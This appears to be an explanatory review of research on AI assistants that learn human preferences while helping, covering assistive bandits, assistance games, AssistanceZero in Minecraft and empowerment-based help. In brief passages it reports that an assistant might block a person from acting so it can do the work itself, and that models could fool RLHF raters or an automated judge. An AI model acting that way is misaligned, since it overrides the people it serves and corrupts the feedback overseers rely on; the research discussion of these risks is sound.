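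An assistant that assumed noisy optimality left four of the five learners worse off than having no help. After five suggestions from an epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling or upper credible limit learner, an observer who made the same assumption also had a worse estimate of the rewards than before seeing any. Knowing that the person is learning is not always enough. An assistant trained for Thompson sampling left the epsilon-greedy learner 2.18 points worse off. The assistant trained for the epsilon-greedy learner helped all four learners that had room to improve.

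The experiments also supported the information bound. Across a dozen simulated policies, assisted regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions conveyed more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82). Policies with less randomness tended to be easier to help.

In another version of the game, the assistant moves first and pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. It sees the person's choice only if it gives up control. The trained assistant first explored, pulling the arms evenly so that the person could learn about them. It then observed which arms the person chose, and pulled the apparent best arm for the remaining rounds. An assistant trained for someone who already knew the rewards skipped the exploration. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful here, because the person could now signal only by actually pulling an arm.

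### Evidence from real people

Lawrence Chan, the first author, reassessed the paper in 2026. Chan regards Proposition 4 as the main result and still thinks the central idea is right, but worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. Chan thinks data from real people, even in a toy problem, would have been a better use of the space than most of the other theorems and much of the experimental material. Training a network against a simulated person also avoids the question of how to model a real person's learning. That question matters because the size of the benefit, and sometimes whether there is any, depends on having the right model, as the table shows.

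In a related Berkeley study, *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played a six-armed bandit game for 30 rounds with suggestions from various algorithms. The roles were reversed, with the program suggesting and the person deciding, and both could see the rewards. Working alone, people had an average regret of 23 (lower is better), as did a standard algorithm that favours less-tried arms. A version that explores less as the end approaches had a regret of 22 alone, yet people did about 6 points better with it than with the standard algorithm. An algorithm that rarely explores had a regret of 36 alone, but people did about as well with it as with the standard one.

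People changed their choice to match a suggestion only about once per game, so most of the suggestions' influence came through later choices. These results support the idea that skill alone doesn't reliably predict how well a pair will do, although the skill that varied here was the adviser's. They don't show whether an assistant can help when it cannot see the rewards.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to people who are too cautious, again using only simulated people. The assistant can see what kind of outcome occurred but not how much the person values it. It estimates those values from the person's choices, correcting for their known bias. In a two-armed game where the riskier arm was better, the assistant raised the average return from 81.98 to 84.12, but the difference was not statistically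 significant ($p = 0.058$). An unbiased learner got 100.44. Where the safer arm was better, the person did significantly better without the assistant, because their caution suited the game.

### Inferring rewards from someone who is learning

Other researchers have asked what an observer can infer from a learner without trying to help. A person who always picks the best arm reveals only which arm that is. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that someone still exploring can also reveal how much worse the other arms are, because they give up on a bad arm sooner than on one that is almost as good as the best. The more often the learner tries an arm, the more precisely an observer can estimate its value. This works only if the learner responds to rewards while exploring. Someone who tries arms at random for a fixed period and then settles on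 the winner reveals nothing about how much worse the others are. The observer must also know which learning algorithm the person uses.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) relaxes that requirement and aims to recover the learner's current beliefs about the arms, which may be wrong. These beliefs are arguably what an assistant most needs, since an assistant that knew them could see that the person in the lock-in example had given up on the unknown arm too early. But the method needs a learner who chooses with some randomness, and it becomes unreliable once the learner settles on one arm. The greedy person doesn't choose randomly and does settle on one arm. The experiments used only simulated data.

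Recommender systems face a similar problem, because users often have to try things before they know whether they like them. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the system observes only whether the user accepts each recommendation. It can still find the best option, but the number of recommendations needed grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error, rather than with $\log(1/\delta)$, as it would if the system observed rewards. Reducing $\delta$ from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many recommendations, compared with about one and a half times as many with observed rewards.

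A follow-up, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), describes the same kind of lock-in as Proposition 4. A user with a wrong first impression keeps turning down the best item and so never gains the experience that would correct the impression. The paper's system can still learn well if the user does, but its guarantee weakens gradually for slower learners and disappears for a user whose estimates never converge to the true values.

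### Helping preferences take shape

Chan and colleagues had to assume how a person learns. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a neural network to recordings of people as they learn. The robot uses this model to plan, accounting for how its own actions will change the person's mind. In one simulation, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. A robot that models learning guides the person firmly at first, so they adopt the better goal and need less help later. A robot that assumes the person's goal is fixed struggles against them and eventually gives up.

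This robot knows from the start which tray is right, whereas the bandit assistant has to learn what the person likes. In the study with real people, ten participants learned how a robot arm responds to their gestures, and their control improved more when the robot actively taught them. That is closer to correcting mistaken beliefs about controls, and it didn't involve preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a more recent theory paper, allows preferences to change from round to round, but the person still acts on a preference they know.

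In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that a language model can learn a user's preferences by asking questions only if the user already has those preferences. Someone buying hiking boots can state a price limit, but may need to see examples before choosing a style, and may need an explanation before forming a view on tread depth. In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

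Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who learn in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences at the start. When the user had to develop them in conversation, the model and user together chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. The models asked questions and showed examples, but they usually gave no explanations, and their descriptions of the examples often repeated features the user already knew about.

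*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to help users discover what they want, rewarding a model for each new, more specific wish that its replies help a simulated user to recognise. The trained models offer several options while the user is vague and refine a single draft once the wishes become clear, much as the bandit assistant explores before it exploits. In creative writing, the best version uncovered 45.2% of the wishes that separated stronger models from weaker ones. The same model uncovered 39.0% when it was only instructed to help users discover what they want, without the training.

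The test with real people was less decisive. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models, and 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, against 80% for the original model. With about 25 people per group, that is a difference of one person. Kim and colleagues also assume that users already have latent wishes, which the model can only bring out. They acknowledge that some people may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what those people want.

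## Whether to learn the reward first or while helping

An assistant that shows a shopper three sweaters to find out which one they like is learning and helping at the same time. Many AI systems do these separately. In reward learning, a system first learns a reward function from human feedback and then optimises it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes this separation explicit. A reward model trained on a user's feedback captures what to achieve, and an agent uses reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it.

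*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, including Dragan, 2020) argues that a single policy should both learn the reward and help. Rohin Shah, the first author and later a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast TalkRL that the paper set out to explain why its underlying models are attractive. He credits those models to Fern and colleagues and to the 2016 assistance game.

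### One policy instead of two modules

Shah describes a reward learner as two modules, one that estimates what the person wants and one that acts on the estimate. The estimate can be a probability for each candidate reward function, in which case the acting module maximises the average reward, weighted by those probabilities. In assistance, a single policy treats the person as part of the environment, and the person's behaviour depends on a hidden reward function $\theta$. The policy is meant to maximise $\theta$ without having access to it, so learning about $\theta$ is useful only if it leads to better help later.

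Like the 2016 game, this reduces to a POMDP. For a fixed model of the person, the value of being in state $s$ with belief $b$ is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s',b') \mid \theta\right].$$

Here $b'$ is the belief the assistant will hold after it sees the person's next response. A reward learner's acting module in effect solves the same equation with $b$ in place of $b'$, because it treats learning as finished. It therefore cannot account for the benefit of learning from an action's outcome, or of keeping other actions available until the person responds.

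In the paper's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and then add it. A reward learner cannot form this plan, because it has one module for asking and another for baking.

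A simpler example, not from the paper, shows how much time such a plan can save. Two dishes share their first two preparation steps, then each needs one step of its own. The person can't name the dish until two steps have passed. A robot that learns first waits for two steps, cooks for three and finishes at step 5. A robot that prepares in the meantime finishes at step 3. If each step takes 10% off the meal's remaining value, the first robot's meal keeps 59% of its full value and the second robot's keeps 73%.

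Combining reward learning with acting also changes which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function as soon as it starts up. It asks when they like to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens invaded. Every answer gives the robot some information about the reward function, but most will never affect what it does. To tell which questions matter, the robot has to predict its own future actions, which is the acting module's job.

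Suppose each question annoys the person enough to take away 1 point, and the answer matters in one episode out of ten. A robot that always asks at the start loses 1 point per episode, while one that asks only when the answer matters loses 0.1 on average. If a wrong guess takes away 5 points and the robot guesses wrong half the time, a robot that never asks loses 0.25 on average. A robot that can ask only at the start should therefore not ask, but it still loses more than a robot that can wait.

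An assistant can also learn from what the person does during the task. In another of Shah's examples, a robot is putting dishes in the dishwasher when it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl. Inverse reinforcement learning, a form of reward learning, treats the demonstration and the robot's own attempt as separate episodes, so a robot trained that way could help only with the next pie.

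### When the difference disappears

One compromise is to alternate between learning and acting, perhaps ten steps of each at a time. Shah says people often suggested this, and that the paper discusses it to show why it doesn't work.

Alternating closes part of the gap. Both dishes begin with the shared steps, so a robot that acts for two steps and then asks will also finish at step 3. But its acting module still plans as though no answer will come. If a shortcut makes the first dish in two steps but doesn't help with the second, then at even odds the module values the shortcut at half of 0.81, or about 0.41, and the shared preparation at half of 0.73, or about 0.36. It therefore takes the shortcut and makes the wrong dish half the time. A planner that accounts for the answer gives the shared preparation its full value of 0.73. The hindsight optimisation that Javdani and colleagues used would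 do the same, although it would never give up reward to ask a question.

No gap remains if all the feedback is free and arrives before the first action. Shah and colleagues define a restricted form of assistance with one phase for communication and another for action, which is equivalent to reward learning. Once the belief $b$ has stopped changing, the expected reward of any course of action is

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \bar{R}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \text{where } \bar{R} = \sum_\theta b(\theta) R_\theta.$$

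The assistant then only has to optimise the average reward function $\bar{R}$, and a separate module can do that just as well. The advantage of assistance therefore depends on the task. A drone's copilot gets new evidence with every input, whereas a program that answers one fully specified request has little left to learn.

### Objections and replies

The argument compares ideal policies. As Shah acknowledges, it leaves open how to find them, and large POMDPs are too hard to solve exactly.

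Shah later raised a more basic doubt about assistance games. They would be a promising route to safe advanced AI if it came from explicit planning or search, but Shah expects it to come from large neural networks. Training selects a network by its behaviour on the training inputs, and many networks can behave identically on those inputs. Only some would track uncertainty about what people want, and nobody knows how to make training produce one of those. Shah has found the framework more useful for thinking about how a system should behave in deployment than about how to train it.

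Shah partly answers this in the TalkRL interview by distinguishing how people train a system from what the trained system does, so human feedback and assistance are compatible. Raters can reward a model for asking a question when an important point is unclear and for guessing when the point is trivial. This could produce a model that behaves like an assistant, though good behaviour in training would not prove that the model reasons like one.

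Another objection is that an assistant eventually has nothing left to learn and then optimises a fixed reward function, just as a reward learner does. Shah replies that fixed reward functions are dangerous mainly because designers are likely to get them wrong, and that an assistant will keep learning as long as the information is worth the delay. This reply depends on a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Shah accepts that even a slightly wrong model might leave little margin for safety.

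Looking back in 2026, Lawrence Chan, who also worked on the 2020 paper, says assistance games never caught on because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022 a cruder form of reward learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had become the default. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tunes the original model to score well. No person acts alongside the AI, and the method does not explicitly account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan adds that it is not at all obvious how to build human learning into real algorithms.

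### A large assistance game in Minecraft

The best evidence against the claim that assistance games are impractical comes from Dragan's own group. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The assistant can also place and break blocks, and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

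A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. A simulated builder had to place or break blocks about 200 times when working alone and 203 times with the PPO assistant, which built none of the house. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so it learns to do almost nothing. When it was rewarded only for its own blocks, with an extra incentive to place the right ones, it built 7% of the house. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with this reward might stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

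AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. That search needs to know the result and reward of each move, which here depend on the hidden blueprint. The new system therefore uses a neural network with four outputs:

- a choice of actions for the assistant
- an estimate of how much reward is still to come
- a prediction of the blueprint, given as probabilities for each block
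- a prediction of the person's next action

At each step of the search, the program tries an action for the assistant, samples a likely response from the person, and uses that response to update its prediction of the blueprint.

This design predicts the goal separately from choosing actions, but its search looks ahead to what the assistant will have learned after each response. It therefore keeps the $b'$ that a reward learner's planner leaves out. Despite the apparent conflict with the 2020 argument, separate components are compatible with assistance if the planner can anticipate future learning.

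The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated builder's actions to 158. After training, it did just as well using the network's choices directly instead of searching. In a separate test, a version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful, which fits the idea that the assistant's help depends on working out the goal over time.

The simulated builder also had to resemble real people. Builders trained purely to earn reward worked much faster than people and were poor predictors of people's actions. The assistants that worked best across different simulated builders were trained with a builder that combined search with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these assistants to compare AssistanceZero with two other kinds of assistant. One learned to predict the builder's next action and acted only when its confidence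 was high, much like a predict-then-act system. The other started from this model and was then trained to imitate a human expert through supervised fine-tuning.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Next-action prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

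Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove the others.

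These results show that a large assistance game is workable, but they don't isolate the benefit of learning while helping. AssistanceZero practised in simulation with rewards computed from the true blueprints, while the fine-tuned assistant learned to imitate an expert from about nine sessions. The study also had no RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF for language models compares single replies, and that a single move in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge.

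They still see assistance games as a possible replacement for RLHF in language models. In RLHF, raters can reward an answer that fools them, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on what the person really wants. RLHF also discourages clarifying questions by judging one reply at a time. In their proposal, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the whole conversation had accomplished it. Because the judge would know the task, the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. But it could still gain by fooling the judge, and the quality of the simulated user would limit the quality of the training.

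### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding a policy close to the best. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives guarantees for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. The paper measures success by assistance regret,

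$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The first sum is the reward the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over $T$ rounds, $r_t$ is the reward the pair actually earned in round $t$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best result that they aim to reach.

Checking every pair of policies is impractical even in small games. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{15}$ pairs, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid this by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each of the person's actions is an item on the menu, and the assistant's response determines what the person gets. The person picks the item that best suits their preference, so an extra item adds less when the menu is already good. Efficient methods for problems with this kind of diminishing returns achieve at least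 $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

With $\alpha$ set to that fraction, the regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person's actions signal a new plan, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can give such a guarantee for a fraction above 63% unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

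The guarantees also require the person to follow an algorithm that computes a good joint plan from their past preferences and rarely changes it, so that the assistant can keep up. Each player takes only one action per round, and the paper leaves longer tasks with a single preference, such as baking Alice's pie, for future work.

### Helping without inferring a reward

Both reward learning and assistance try to find out what the person wants. A rival approach tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is their ability to bring about different outcomes. A common definition is

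$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s' \mid s),$$

where $a$ is a sequence of the person's actions, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $I$ is the mutual information between them. If every sequence has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. As an illustration, someone who can reach two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment. An assistant that opens doors until they can reach eight rooms raises this to 3 bits without guessing where they want to go.

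*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, including Dragan, 2020) tested this idea against assistants that infer a goal. Empowerment avoided some of the failures that occur when the goal is ambiguous or missing from the assistant's list of candidates. It takes a lot of computation when states vary continuously, so Du and colleagues used a substitute that is faster to compute, which helped people play Lunar Lander.

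Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply empowerment to language models. They argue that existing training methods encourage a model to finish tasks by itself when it should hand over important decisions. Their method, Empower, learns from existing text and needs no human ratings or inferred reward. On difficult coding questions, it nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate (an average increase of 192%) compared with a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Because the programmer was simulated, the result doesn't show how much control real programmers want to keep.

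An assistant that pursues only empowerment doesn't have to infer what a person wants from their behaviour, but it gives up some useful help. In the example with two dishes, it would have reason to do the shared preparation and keep both dishes possible. Once the person had named a dish, the assistant would have no reason to cook it, because finishing one dish rules out the other.
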